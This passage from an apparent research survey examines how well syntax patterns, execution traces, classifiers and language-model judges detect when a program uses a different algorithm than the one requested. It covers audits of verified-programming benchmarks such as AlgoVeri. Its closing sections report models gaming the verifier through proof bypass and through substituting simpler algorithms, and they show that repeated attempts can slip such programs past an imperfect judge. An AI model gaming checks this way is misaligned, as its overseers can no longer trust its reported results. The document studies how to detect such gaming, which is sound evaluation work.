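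One branch of the new tree uses program length, which is irrelevant to the choice of algorithm. Aari again classified four student merge sorts as tail recursive, which would have caused them to be labelled quicksorts. To separate them, C4.5 added a rule that a tail-recursive program without a well-chosen pivot is a quicksort if it has at most 73 lines and a merge sort if it has more. Adding enough print statements to such a quicksort could therefore change its label to merge sort. The four merge sorts were long because they contained a course-supplied template with code to generate and print a random array.

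One researcher took about three months to extend the method to ten more algorithms, including searches and graph algorithms. Its estimated accuracy on 222 programs was 97.3%. Taherkhani and Malmi suggest that a teacher review the submissions the classifier rejects, and both studies recommend wording its feedback to students as a suggestion, not a grade.

### Key values

Running a program can provide evidence that may not be apparent from its text. In *Feedback Generation for Performance Problems in Introductory Programming Assignments*, Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2014) start from the observation that programs that use the same strategy tend to compute the same important intermediate values in the same order on the same input. They call these key values.

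For the lower-bound task, the natural key values are the positions that a program inspects. On the array 3, 8, 8, 15, 21, these are:

| Program | Target 16 | Target 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scan | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Binary search with `mid := low` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Binary search with a loop | 2, 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Recursive binary search | 2, 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Binary search with `high` starting at n − 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

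JPlag's tokens and the syntax trees made the program with `mid := low` look like a binary search, but it now looks exactly like the linear scan. The loop and the recursive version looked different before and now match. The last program is a legitimate variant that treats `high` as the last position still to be searched, so it calculates different midpoints.

A teacher takes a sample program for each strategy and marks the expressions to observe. The tool runs the sample and the student's program on the same inputs and records the values of their expressions. It then tries to pair each marked expression with a separate expression in the student's program. The pairing must be the same for all inputs, and the teacher's values must appear in the same order among the student's. Where a strategy has harmless variations, such as the two ways of handling `high`, the teacher can add a yes-or-no switch,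 and the tool tries both settings.

Partial matching, as Gulwani and colleagues define it, lets the student's program produce extra values between the matching ones. That is too lenient for this audit. With target 22, the binary search inspects 2 and 4, which the linear scan also inspects in that order, so the scan would match. Full matching allows no extra values at the paired expressions and requires the sample to account for every loop pass and library call. Gulwani and colleagues use partial matching to find known inefficiencies and full matching to recognise efficient solutions.

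The choice of input also matters, because every program in the table inspects only position 0 of a one-element array. Gulwani and colleagues advise choosing inputs that trigger a program's worst case. An auditor could also apply the written criterion directly to the recorded positions. If a program's first comparison on a 1,000-element array is at position 0 and the target is larger, that comparison rules out only one element, whereas the first comparison in any ordinary binary search rules out about half. This check would not need a separate sample for each way of calculating the midpoint.

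Finding the right pairing is NP-complete, as is matching dependence graphs. One string-sorting problem had 13 marked expressions and up to 110 candidates in a student's program, which allows about 10²⁶ pairings. After discarding every pair of expressions whose values don't match on their own, the tool had to try at most 866 pairings. It took less than half a second on most programs and 22 seconds on the slowest.

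Gulwani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of correct C# programs:

| | Online exercises | University course |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 3 | 21 |
| Correct programs | 2,316 | 732 |
| Strategies | 16 | 66 |
| Programs inspected by hand | 66 (3%) | 149 (20%) |
| Time to write the specifications | 95 minutes | 266 minutes |

As with syntax-tree patterns, the effort is worthwhile mainly when each problem has many submissions. The online exercises had 772 correct programs per problem, compared with about 35 in the course.

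The tool eventually matched every program with the right strategy, which Gulwani and colleagues confirmed by hand. This is less impressive than a perfect score on new programs would be, because whenever a program matched nothing, they read it and either wrote a new specification or loosened an old one, and they continued until every program matched. The result does show that a few key values were enough to describe all 82 strategies.

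The teacher decides what counts as a strategy. For the problem of checking whether two strings are anagrams, a single specification covered every solution that sorted the strings, whether by bubble sort, binary insertion sort or a library call, because it observed only the sorted string. This is sensible when any sorting is slower than necessary, but in an audit of a sorting task it could not tell sorting algorithms apart, because every verified submission produces the sorted list. An audit has to observe intermediate values.

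Gulwani and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be wrong because it runs programs on only a few inputs, usually one or two per problem. A program that switches to bubble sort only at lengths the auditor never tries will pass.

### PyBryt and the library sort

*PYBRYT* (Pyles, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to Python. The teacher marks expected values in a reference solution. PyBryt then rewrites the student's code so that every intermediate result is stored in a variable, runs it in a debugger and searches the recorded values for the marked ones. The match doesn't depend on names or on how the student divides the code into functions.

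The main PyBryt example is an insertion sort problem with the input 55, 111, −33, 65, 1001, −362, 451. One student calls Python's `sorted`, and the program passes the unit test. PyBryt confirms that the output is right but reports that the outer loop, the inner loop and the insertion sort as a whole are missing. After its second pass, a real insertion sort has −33, 55 and 111 at the front and the other four numbers untouched. This intermediate list never appears when the student calls `sorted`, because the function returns only the finished list. Another student writes a real insertion sort whose outer loop stops one element early. That program fails the output check but passes the check on the inner loop, which helps a teacher distinguish a bug from a substitution.

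A teacher can also require values to appear in a certain order, or forbid certain values. For a task that asks for the largest number in a list, Pyles and colleagues forbid the sorted list, because sorting does unnecessary work. An auditor could forbid a rival algorithm's key values in the same way, but would need to choose the input carefully. If the input list is already sorted, for example, the forbidden value is present from the start.

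Different faithful programs may need different references. PyBryt lets the teacher supply several, because a reference that finds the median by sorting would reject quickselect, a faster method that never sorts the whole list. A check can also be too loose. Insertion sort with swaps produces the same list after each outer pass as the usual version, which shifts elements, so a check on those lists would accept the swapping version, while Aari's later tree puts it in a separate class.

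Pyles and colleagues illustrate the tool with examples but don't report error rates. They warn that it doesn't suit parallel programs, slow programs or programs with very large objects in memory, and that randomised algorithms need a fixed seed.

### Neural classifiers and variable names

Neural networks can learn to recognise algorithms without hand-made features or marked values. GraphCodeBERT, a network pretrained on source code and on how data flows between variables, identified the algorithm in sorting, searching and shortest-path assignments with 96–99% accuracy. It did better than code-similarity measures and classifiers that compare trees or graphs. The task is close to a fidelity audit because all the programs in a group do the same job and the possible algorithms are known in advance.

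The network did best after training on scrambled code, in which arbitrary words consistently replaced the names programmers had chosen, and it then also classified obfuscated programs correctly. The improvement suggests that, with ordinary training, the network relies partly on names, which are an easy but unreliable clue in student code. *Modular Tree Network for Source Code Representation Learning* (2021) avoids this clue by removing names before classifying programs, because the names programmers choose closely follow the problem description.

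Roldan, Jana and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Algorithm Implementation Structures for Multilabel Classification via CodeBERT*, use a related network that can give a program several labels, which would suit tasks that require a combination, such as recursion and a particular data structure. They use the term "task constraint feedback" for checks of whether a submission respects the task's constraints, a category that includes fidelity audits.

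Names and comments can mislead even a simple rule-based classifier. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) labels programs written by language models and finds that the stated method is often fast, but the code uses plain enumeration or recursion with stored results. Its classifier therefore blanks out comments and text strings before looking for evidence. It still counts names such as `dp` and `memo` as signs of dynamic programming, so a misleading variable name could lead to a wrong label.

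### From classrooms to verified programs

Benchmarks of verified programs often use textbook tasks, so an auditor can list the likely strategies as a teacher would. The verifier also gives a stronger guarantee of correctness than the tests in these studies did. But Aari reads Java, PyBryt runs Python, and the key-value tool runs C#, so each would need a translation step or a new front end.

Proof code would badly disrupt Aari in particular. Both decision trees first test whether the program is recursive, and Dafny programmers often prove a fact about a list with a lemma that calls itself on a shorter list. If an auditor left such a lemma in, Aari would treat an ordinary insertion sort as recursive and classify it as a quicksort or a merge sort. The proof would also add lines and variables, and an annotated quicksort could easily exceed 73 lines.

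Methods that run the program avoid this problem in Dafny and Verus, because compiling removes the proof. Running the program can still be awkward. Lean allows definitions that can be used in proofs but not executed, and a function in a larger project may need complicated inputs. The inputs also have to satisfy the precondition.

Key values can also change with programming style. For the list [4, 3, 1, 2], a typical insertion sort with loops produces [3, 4, 1, 2], [1, 3, 4, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4]. The usual recursive version in Lean sorts the rest of the list before inserting the first element, so it produces [2], [1, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 4]. The two have only the final list in common. An auditor who took key values from the loop version would falsely flag the Lean program, unless a second reference covered it.

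## Tests of language models as algorithm-recognition judges

Syntax-tree patterns, key values and trained classifiers all need more work for each algorithm added. An algorithm-recognition judge needs only a question in ordinary language and can read Java, Rust or Dafny without a new parser. But researchers have asked these judges quite different questions and have rarely checked the answers on the kinds of programs that an auditor has to tell apart.

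### Three ways to ask

An auditor can ask whether the code implements a named algorithm, which algorithm on a list it implements, or how closely it matches on a scale. The binary search with `mid := low` is a linear scan, but if the auditor asks only whether it is a binary search, its variable names and loop shape both suggest yes. A choice between "binary search", "linear scan" and "something else" at least includes the algorithm the auditor is worried about.

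The list needs that last option, which Aari lacked when it labeled library calls as bubble sorts. A list also makes some mistakes harmless. If the task requires merge sort and the judge mistakes an insertion sort for a selection sort, the audit still rejects the program.

A scale lets the auditor decide later how strict to be. But each point on it needs a careful definition, because a middle score could mean either that the judge is unsure or that the program is clearly an unusual version of the algorithm.

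### A yes-or-no test of Code Llama

Neumüller and colleagues compared their syntax-tree patterns with the seven-billion-parameter version of Code Llama-Instruct, an open model from 2023. For each of the six algorithms, they asked the model whether each method in the relevant part of BigCloneEval implemented the algorithm, yes or no. The question alone worked badly in early trials, so they put two worked examples before it: a reference implementation with the answer "yes", and a method that generates a random password with the answer "no".

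Their counts, averaged over three runs, give these rates:

| Algorithm | Implementations accepted | Recall | Other methods accepted | False-accept rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 20 of 21 | 0.95 | 190 of 1,281 | 14.8% | 0.10 |
| Greatest common divisor | 20 of 23 | 0.87 | 60 of 2,001 | 3.0% | 0.25 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 209 of 212 | 0.99 | 80 of 3,396 | 2.4% | 0.72 |
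| Palindrome test | 166 of 168 | 0.99 | 334 of 3,567 | 9.4% | 0.33 |
| Bubble sort | 162 of 167 | 0.97 | 2,233 of 23,287 | 9.6% | 0.07 |
| Binary search | 396 of 403 | 0.98 | 9,226 of 57,487 | 16.0% | 0.04 |

The model's average F1 was 0.35, compared with 0.74 for the patterns, and the model took 17 to 376 times as long. It is clearly worse than the patterns for searching a large code base. The comparison is less clear for an audit, because the low precision comes mostly from the mix of methods. Other methods outnumber the bubble sorts by about 139 to 1, so even a modest false-accept rate produces more false matches than correct ones. In an audit of 80 faithful submissions and 20 substituted ones, the model's accept rates for bubble sort would give a precision of 0.98.

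The model also accepted nearly all the binary searches, while the pattern missed about three quarters of them. The main reason to use a language model here is that it can recognize an algorithm despite differences in style, so it raises few false flags.

The false-accept rates are harder to apply to algorithm substitution. As in the test of the patterns, most of the other methods were unrelated code, so the rate on similar algorithms such as insertion sort could be far above 10%. A smaller error inflates the measured rates, because correct implementations that BigCloneEval doesn't label count as wrong matches.

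### Scores instead of yes or no

That test predates current systems by three years, and the same group has since tested somewhat newer models. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* tests GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all released in 2024. The researchers added a seventh algorithm, matrix transposition, and put 70% of the methods, about 73,500, in a test set and the rest in a validation set.

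They compared asking a yes-or-no question with asking for a score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the code does not implement the algorithm, and 1 means it has similarities but most likely does not implement it. A score of 2 means the code appears to implement the algorithm but may not fully match its specification, 3 means it most likely implements it with minor variations, and 4 means it implements it. A method counts as a match if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

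Both questions produced almost the same F1, so the advantage of scores is that the threshold is adjustable. All three models tended to accept, and the best thresholds for the plain question were 3 or 4. Even at a threshold of 4, the precision of GPT-4o mini and Llama was below 0.7.

These definitions mix confidence with closeness. A recursive binary search and a suspicious program that the judge can't quite work out could both get a 3. An auditor would do better to ask for the two separately.

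The choice of threshold affects an audit more than it affects F1. The researchers tried every threshold for each setup and reported the one with the highest F1. For the plain question, Mixtral's best threshold was 3 on the test set, with a recall of 0.90, and 4 on the validation set, with a recall of 0.69. F1 changed only from 0.67 to 0.72, but an audit would have flagged 31% of faithful programs instead of 10%. Choosing the threshold on the same data used to compute the score also inflates the score slightly.

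### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers next put worked examples in front of the question, each with a score that three of them had agreed on. Positive examples implement the algorithm and negative ones don't. In each cell below, the figures are precision, recall and F1, averaged over the seven algorithms:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
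| Question only | 0.64 / 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Two negative examples | 0.71 / 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.86 / 0.71 |
| Two positive examples | 0.73 / 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Two of each | 0.77 / 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Four of each | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.77 / 0.75 |
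| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.59 / 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.85 / 0.72 |

Two positive examples in the prompt brought most of the gain in F1. They raised Llama's time per method from 0.33 to 0.48 seconds, while eight examples raised it to one second and added one more point of F1. Two positive examples also cut Llama's misses from 20% to 8%, but they raised Mixtral's from 10% to 27%, even though Mixtral's F1 improved by eight points. The test included so many unrelated methods that a judge could improve its F1 by rejecting more of them, even if it also rejected more real implementations. An audit has few or no unrelated programs, so the prompt with the best F1 here may be a poor choice for an audit.

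The kind of negative example also mattered. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried both random code and code that resembles the algorithm as negative examples, such as insertion sort for bubble sort and linear search for binary search. The similar code generally worked better. They suggest that it helps a model with edge cases, where the code does a related job but doesn't meet the algorithm's exact description. This is plausible, because a model can learn from a linear search what falls just outside binary search, whereas it can learn from a password generator only that unrelated code should get a "no".

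The examples can therefore act as an unwritten criterion, and an auditor has to make sure it is the right one. The researchers also used ternary search, which splits the range into thirds, as a negative example for binary search. But ternary search meets the criterion suggested earlier for the sorted-array task, that each comparison must rule out at least a quarter of the remaining elements. A judge with this example in its prompt might reject programs the auditor meant to accept.

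Step-by-step reasoning improved only Mixtral's score, and an easier test set may explain that gain. To save time, the researchers tested reasoning on a reduced set with a tenth of the negatives for bubble sort and binary search, but used the full set for Llama and Mixtral in the other rows. GPT-4o mini, which they tested only on the reduced set, went from 0.69 to 0.68 with reasoning. Llama's recall fell to 0.65, and its time per method rose to more than 21 seconds.

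The researchers suggest that the models may have been too small to benefit. They also limited the reasoning to 300 tokens, which is short for working through a loop. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so this result is weak evidence about current judges.

### Filtering with static patterns first

The largest improvement came from filtering out most of the code before using the models. The filter rejects methods that are unlikely to implement the algorithm, and the model scores the rest.

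The simplest filter looks for words. For bubble sort, it lets a method through if the text contains `bubble` or `sort`, or at least three generic names such as `temp`, `i` and `j`. A narrower version drops the most generic words and requires more matches. Structural filters use the syntax-tree language from AlDeSCo instead. The light ones require only a prominent feature, such as two nested loops around a conditional array assignment, and the full ones are the patterns from the earlier paper. On the test set, with the plain scoring question, the results were:

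| Filter | Methods removed | Real implementations lost | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Broad keywords | 72.4% | 18 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Narrow keywords | 89.8% | 131 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Full patterns | 97.5% | 239 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.78–0.79 |

The light structural filter removed 97.1% of the methods, including 99 real implementations. Across the three models, it raised precision by 9 to 21 points and F1 by 3 to 5. With Mixtral's best prompt, it would cut the running time from about 19 hours to 33 minutes.

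On the validation set, all three models reached an F1 of 0.81 with the full patterns, with a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.85 or 0.86. However, the reported gain of up to 12 points on the test set is slightly overstated. No full pattern existed for transposing a matrix, so the full-pattern average covers six algorithms, while the average it is compared with covers seven.

This arrangement suits searching a large code base much better than auditing. In an audit, a program has to pass both the filter and the judge, so every implementation the filter misses is wrongly flagged, whatever the model would have decided. Although average recall was 0.75, the full patterns missed 77% of the binary searches in the test set, which accounted for 218 of the 239 missed implementations.

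The benefit would also shrink, because the filters mostly removed unrelated code. The keyword filter would let nearly every verified sorting program through. The light bubble sort filter would accept an exchange sort, which also has two nested loops around a conditional assignment. A filter written to exclude likely rival algorithms could still help. A safer approach would be to run the pattern and the judge side by side and have a person read the programs on which they disagree.

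### What these rates would mean for an audit

Without examples or filters, the three models had recalls of 0.80 to 0.92. If their recall were the same in an audit, they would flag 8 to 20 of every 100 faithful programs. Counting every flag as a substitution would then give a substitution rate of up to 20%, even if no submission used the wrong algorithm.

The published averages don't give an exact false-accept rate, but they allow a rough estimate for bubble sort. The test set has 117 bubble sorts and 16,301 other methods. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6, a judge would accept about 105 bubble sorts and 70 other methods. Its false-accept rate would be 0.4%, well below Code Llama's 9.6%. But if the other methods included 50 insertion and selection sorts, the judge could accept all 50 and still have that rate.

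The false-flag results might not apply to verified textbook solutions either. In BigCloneEval, an algorithm is often part of a longer method that does other things. Verified textbook solutions are usually short, which should make recognition easier, but proof annotations could make it harder. The judges also relied partly on identifier names, which can lead to false matches or missed ones.

### Detecting techniques from a list

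Research on the creativity of language models has produced a detector for the second kind of question. In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to solve easy contest problems without using techniques from earlier solutions. To check compliance, they gave GPT-4 each program and a list of 34 entries, from *if statement* and *for loop* to *binary search* and *dynamic programming*, and asked it to pick all that applied.

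In a pilot, GPT-4 found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer identified. Lu and colleagues don't report precision, and a detector that always returned the whole list of techniques would have 100% recall. The common techniques are also easy to find, which could raise the overall figure. If, for illustration, nine tenths of the techniques in the pilot were basic constructs such as loops and GPT-4 found all of them, it would have found only 40% of the rest.

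The list would be too coarse for many audits anyway. It has a single entry for *sorting*, so a merge sort and a bubble sort could get the same labels.

Errors also add up when a check forbids several techniques. If the detector wrongly reported each of five forbidden techniques in 5% of programs, and these errors were independent, about 23% of compliant programs would fail. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the constraints in 75.4% of solutions with one forbidden technique and in 14.4% with five. Most of that drop is probably real, since a program with no loops or conditionals is hard to write, but it is unknown how much of it came from detector errors. GPT-4 was both the detector and one of the models tested. *CreativityPrism* (2025) later reused the detector with the same model.

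### Newer judges that compare two programs

The most relevant test of recent models comes from *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), a study of how varied their solutions are. Jangra and Muresan gave six models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of correct C++ solutions to the same contest problem. Each model rated each pair as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. The instructions count recursive and looping versions of the same method as a variation, and a brute-force and an optimized solution as distinct.

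This is close to what an audit needs, because both programs in each pair solve the same problem. On 100 random pairs, the rank correlation between judges ranged from about 0.46 to 0.74, where 1 means that two judges put the pairs in the same order. Jangra and Muresan also compared each judge with the majority verdict of the other five. Given a random pair that the majority considers different and another that it considers the same, the judge rates the first as more different about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A comparison of dependence graphs scored 66% against the majority of all six judges.

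Jangra and Muresan conclude that the judges rank pairs in much the same order but disagree about how similar a pair must be to count as "the same algorithm". One would expect this disagreement without a detailed criterion, so a more specific question might reduce it. But agreement among the models would not show that they are accurate, since all six could mistake the `mid := low` program for a binary search.

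They used models as the standard because people also find algorithm recognition hard. They cite *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators compared pairs of programs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.58 for programs 100 to 500 edits apart and 0.25 for programs more than 500 edits apart. The average pair of C++ solutions in the contest data is at least 1,800 edits apart.

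In the same study, models also gave conflicting answers to two kinds of question. Jangra and Muresan had three of the cheaper models select 7,623 pairs of solutions that used different algorithms. One model then labeled every program by general approach, technique and data structure, choosing from 99 labels. Both programs got the same labels in 675 pairs (9%), and only the data structure labels differed in another 1,672 (22%). Some of these pairs may differ in ways that the labels can't express, and in others a judge must have been wrong. Human labels would be needed to distinguish these cases.

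That uncertainty affects a result that resembles a substitution rate. When Jangra and Muresan told models to use the less usual of two known approaches, the requested approach appeared in the labels 34.7% of the time, up from 15.4% without the instruction. Models evidently often fall back on their usual approach, but the 34.7% would also be too low if the labeler failed to recognize the requested approach in some solutions.

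A set of 30 hand-made pairs provides a check that doesn't depend on models. Six of the pairs do the same thing in different code, such as a recursive and a looping depth-first search, and 17 reach the same result in different ways, such as quicksort and bubble sort. Jangra and Muresan trained a small similarity model on the judges' verdicts, and its average similarity was 0.87 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. A method that runs both programs and compares their intermediate states scored 1.00 and 0.46. This wider gap, like the results from using key values on student programs, suggests that audits should include running the code wherever possible.

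### A model's verdict as a hint

*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) gives the language model a much smaller role. The benchmark alters contest problems so that the original algorithm gives wrong answers or exceeds the time or memory limit, then checks which algorithm a model uses. Each problem comes with labels for expected and forbidden algorithms. For example, a problem might list a lazy segment tree, which updates whole ranges of an array efficiently, as expected, and a solution that only precomputes running totals as forbidden. A language model can suggest a label, but a solution gets credit only if a program finds structural evidence for that label in the code.

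The full check has three layers. The first estimates running time and memory use from the syntax tree, and the second looks for evidence that supports the labels. The third runs the solution on four input sizes and fits a curve to the running times. If the exponent of the curve exceeds the target by more than 0.15, the solution is too slow. When the evidence is incomplete, the verdict is "uncertain".

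Song and colleagues tested language models as algorithm-recognition judges on 280 labeled solutions, including 80 that used the old algorithm and 60 that used brute force. BigCloneEval has few such close alternatives.

| Check | Slow solutions passed as optimal | Optimal solutions failed as slow | Uncertain | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time only | 9.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 74.5% |
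| Syntax tree only | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 86.9% |
| Syntax tree and labels | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 89.2% |
| All three | 2.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 91.8% |

The structural evidence clearly helps, and running time does worst on its own. The exact rates are less certain, because the last row adds up to 103.9%, so its figures must overlap or have different denominators. The labels in this test also record whether a solution is fast enough, which doesn't show whether it uses the intended algorithm. Song and colleagues did not measure how well the model's suggestions would have done alone.

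Two other tests compare models with people, but on related tasks. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro graded written plans for solving contest problems, with an expert's solution for reference. Its grades agreed strongly with an expert's on whether a plan was correct, and moderately on why a plan was wrong. "Wrong algorithm" was one of the possible reasons. Code is harder to judge in one respect, because a plan usually names its method.

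*SciCoQA* (2026) has models list the places where research code departs from the paper that describes it, a task very close to a fidelity audit. It also repeats the test without the paper to measure how much a model can infer from comments or what it already knows. Auditors could use a similar control by removing the task description. If a judge then identifies a different algorithm, the description was probably influencing its verdict.

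### What a validation set needs

None of these tests gives both error rates for a current judge on verified programs. An auditor who wants them has to build a validation set, probably from scratch. *Flagging poor algorithm choice* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, says its author knows of no large source of examples of good and poor algorithm choice.

The set should consist of programs that meet the same specification and use different algorithms. For the sorted-array task, with the same criterion as before (which allows a scan once fewer than 16 elements remain), it could include:

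| Program | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Binary search with a loop | Faithful |
| Recursive binary search | Faithful |
| Binary search that stores the start and length of the range | Faithful |
| Binary search that scans the last dozen elements | Faithful |
| Ternary search | Faithful |
| Plain linear scan | Substituted |
| Binary search with `mid := low` | Substituted |
| Jump search, which checks every 1,000th element and then scans | Substituted |

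Ternary search and jump search are useful test cases because a judge can't classify them by name alone. Almost any judge would score well on a set containing only loop-based binary searches and plain scans.

People should label the programs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and at least two should label each one. The low agreement that Lee and colleagues found shows the risk of asking vague questions. In *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025), annotators agreed poorly when they gave each program a single label, but very well when they labeled individual lines and a simple rule combined the results. For binary search, annotators could mark the line that chooses the next position and the lines that discard part of the range, which would make them look directly at `mid := low`. Programs on which they still disagree should stay in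 the set with the label "unclear", because leaving them out would make the judge appear more accurate than it is.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. Passing the test can justify using a judge to label more programs, but it doesn't provide the error rates an audit needs, because a model could match annotators who make many mistakes.

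The programs should also come from the setting the auditor cares about. Results on Java methods don't establish how a judge handles Lean programs, where recursion replaces most loops, or Dafny files in which the proof is longer than the program. Ideally, the faithful and substituted programs would be real submissions from the models under audit, with hand-written rivals to fill the gaps. The auditor should report the rates separately for each algorithm, because they can vary widely. Even within one study, Code Llama's false-accept rate ranged from 2.4% for Fibonacci numbers to 16.0% for binary search.

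Small test sets leave the error rate of a judge uncertain. If a judge accepts 5 of 50 substituted programs, its estimated false-accept rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. If it accepts 50 of 500, the interval is about 8% to 13%. A judge that accepts none of 50 could still have a true rate of nearly 6%. These intervals assume that the programs are independent, so they don't apply to a set of 50 light edits of the same linear scan.

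The auditor needs one set of programs for choosing the prompt, examples and threshold, and another for measuring the error rates. Mixtral's rate of missed implementations rose from 10% to 31% when the threshold changed by one point, so the auditor has to settle these choices before measuring. The measured rates apply only to that model and prompt, and the auditor has to measure again after changing either.

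## What audits of verified-programming benchmarks have found

Researchers already use language-model judges to decide which verified programs count as solutions, even without measured error rates for them. AlgoVeri provides the most direct evidence because Zhao and colleagues publish its scores from before and after the audit.

### How AlgoVeri checks the algorithm

AlgoVeri has 77 textbook tasks, including sorting, heaps, segment trees, graph algorithms, dynamic programming and Gaussian elimination. Experts wrote equivalent specifications for each task in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

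A model receives a plain-language description of the task and a file with the specification but no program or proof. It returns a completed file. If the verifier rejects the file, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for up to 15 rounds (8 for GPT-5.3 Codex). Once the verifier accepts a file, a language-model judge compares the code with the description. The model doesn't receive the judge's verdict, so it gets no chance to correct a wrong algorithm.

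In the maximum-flow task, the judge has to catch programs that meet the postcondition without using the requested algorithm. The program must compute the most that can flow through a network from one point to another when each link has a limited capacity. A comment in the file specifies the Edmonds-Karp algorithm, which repeatedly finds the path with spare capacity that has the fewest links and sends as much as possible along it. The postcondition requires only that some valid flow has the returned value and that no valid flow has a higher one. A program that tries every whole-number flow can meet it, and so can one that chooses its paths by depth-first search, although on some networks the number of paths it has to find then grows with the capacities.

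Other tasks may specify the method less precisely. The file for finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list refers only to "the LIS algorithm", which could mean the well-known quadratic method or a faster O(n log n) one. Unless the description specifies one, the judge should accept both.

In their prompt, Zhao and colleagues tell the judge that a student has submitted an answer that passes the verifier. They explain that the description may require an approach that the preconditions and postconditions can't express, as when a student submits a bubble sort for a task that asks for quicksort. They also ban built-in routines, including a library's quicksort, because the benchmark tests whether a model can verify an algorithm from scratch. They ask the judge to look for tricks such as `sorry`, an empty function body, or a call to a verified function whose implementation is missing. The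 judge writes an analysis and then answers yes or no.

This prompt states the audit's purpose clearly, but it doesn't define which variants of an algorithm are acceptable or let the judge answer "unclear". Warning the judge that the student may be cheating could also make it more likely to flag faithful programs that look unusual.

A model under test can also fail for breaking the ban on built-in routines without having been told about it. The standard instructions forbid constructs such as `assume` and `sorry` but don't mention library routines, so the model is told of the ban only if the task's own description includes it.

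### Scores before and after the judge

Gemini-3 Flash's score in Dafny fell from 55.84% to 40.26% after the judge's verdicts, or from 43 tasks to 31. GPT-5.3 Codex's score in Lean halved, from 23.38% to 11.69% (18 tasks to 9). Devstral 2, an open model that had ten attempts at each task, fell from 33.77% to 18.18% in Dafny (26 tasks to 14). Converting all the published percentages to numbers of tasks gives this table:

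| Model | Attempts per task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 | 38 → 33 | 11 → 9 | 18 → 9 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1 | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 32 → 23 or 24 | 6 → 5 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 34 → 22 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 25 → 23 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | 27 → 26 | 9 → 8 | 4 → 4 |
| Devstral 2 | 10 | 26 → 14 | 11 → 10 | 5 → 5 |

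GPT-5 mini's final score in Dafny is uncertain because the published figure, 30.47%, isn't a whole number of tasks out of 77.

Zhao and colleagues describe Gemini's drop in Dafny as about 15% of all 77 tasks. For studying substitution, it makes more sense to divide by the number of verified solutions. The judge rejected 12 of those 43 solutions, or 28%.

Some scores hardly changed. Gemini lost one of its 20 tasks in Verus, and GPT-5 mini lost none of its four in Lean. However, four programs are too few to rule out frequent rejections. A judge that rejected half of GPT-5 mini's verified Lean programs on average would still accept all four about 6% of the time.

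The differences between languages are harder to explain. Across all rows, the judge removed 8 of 77 solved tasks in Verus and 19 of 63 in Lean, and GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-OSS-120B account for 18 of those 19 Lean tasks. Perhaps the models could verify only the easier Verus tasks, whose intended algorithms were simple enough to prove. In Lean, the two models may have relied on library routines more than the others did. Results for individual tasks would help test both explanations.

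In the rows with ten attempts, a task presumably counts as solved if any attempt passes. On average, a single attempt by Qwen3-Next-80B verified 23.77% of the tasks, and 17.27% remained after the judge, so the judge rejected about 27% of the verified solutions. With ten attempts, the model verified 27 tasks, and on 26 of them at least one attempt also passed the judge. This could mean that Qwen can usually prove the intended algorithm but doesn't always use it, or that the judge is inconsistent.

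Ten attempts also give the judge ten chances to make a mistake in the model's favor. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of substituted programs, and its errors are independent. If a model submits ten substituted programs for the same task, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

### Proof bypass, simpler algorithms and library calls

Zhao and colleagues examined the outputs and described two kinds of failure: proof bypass and algorithm substitution (which they call algorithmic degeneracy). Their example of substitution is union-find without path compression.

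That example fits the idea that models choose what is easier to prove. Using path compression makes the proof harder but doesn't affect whether the verifier accepts the program. With path compression, `find` changes the parent pointers, so the proof has to show that every element still leads to the same root and that the new pointers never form a cycle.

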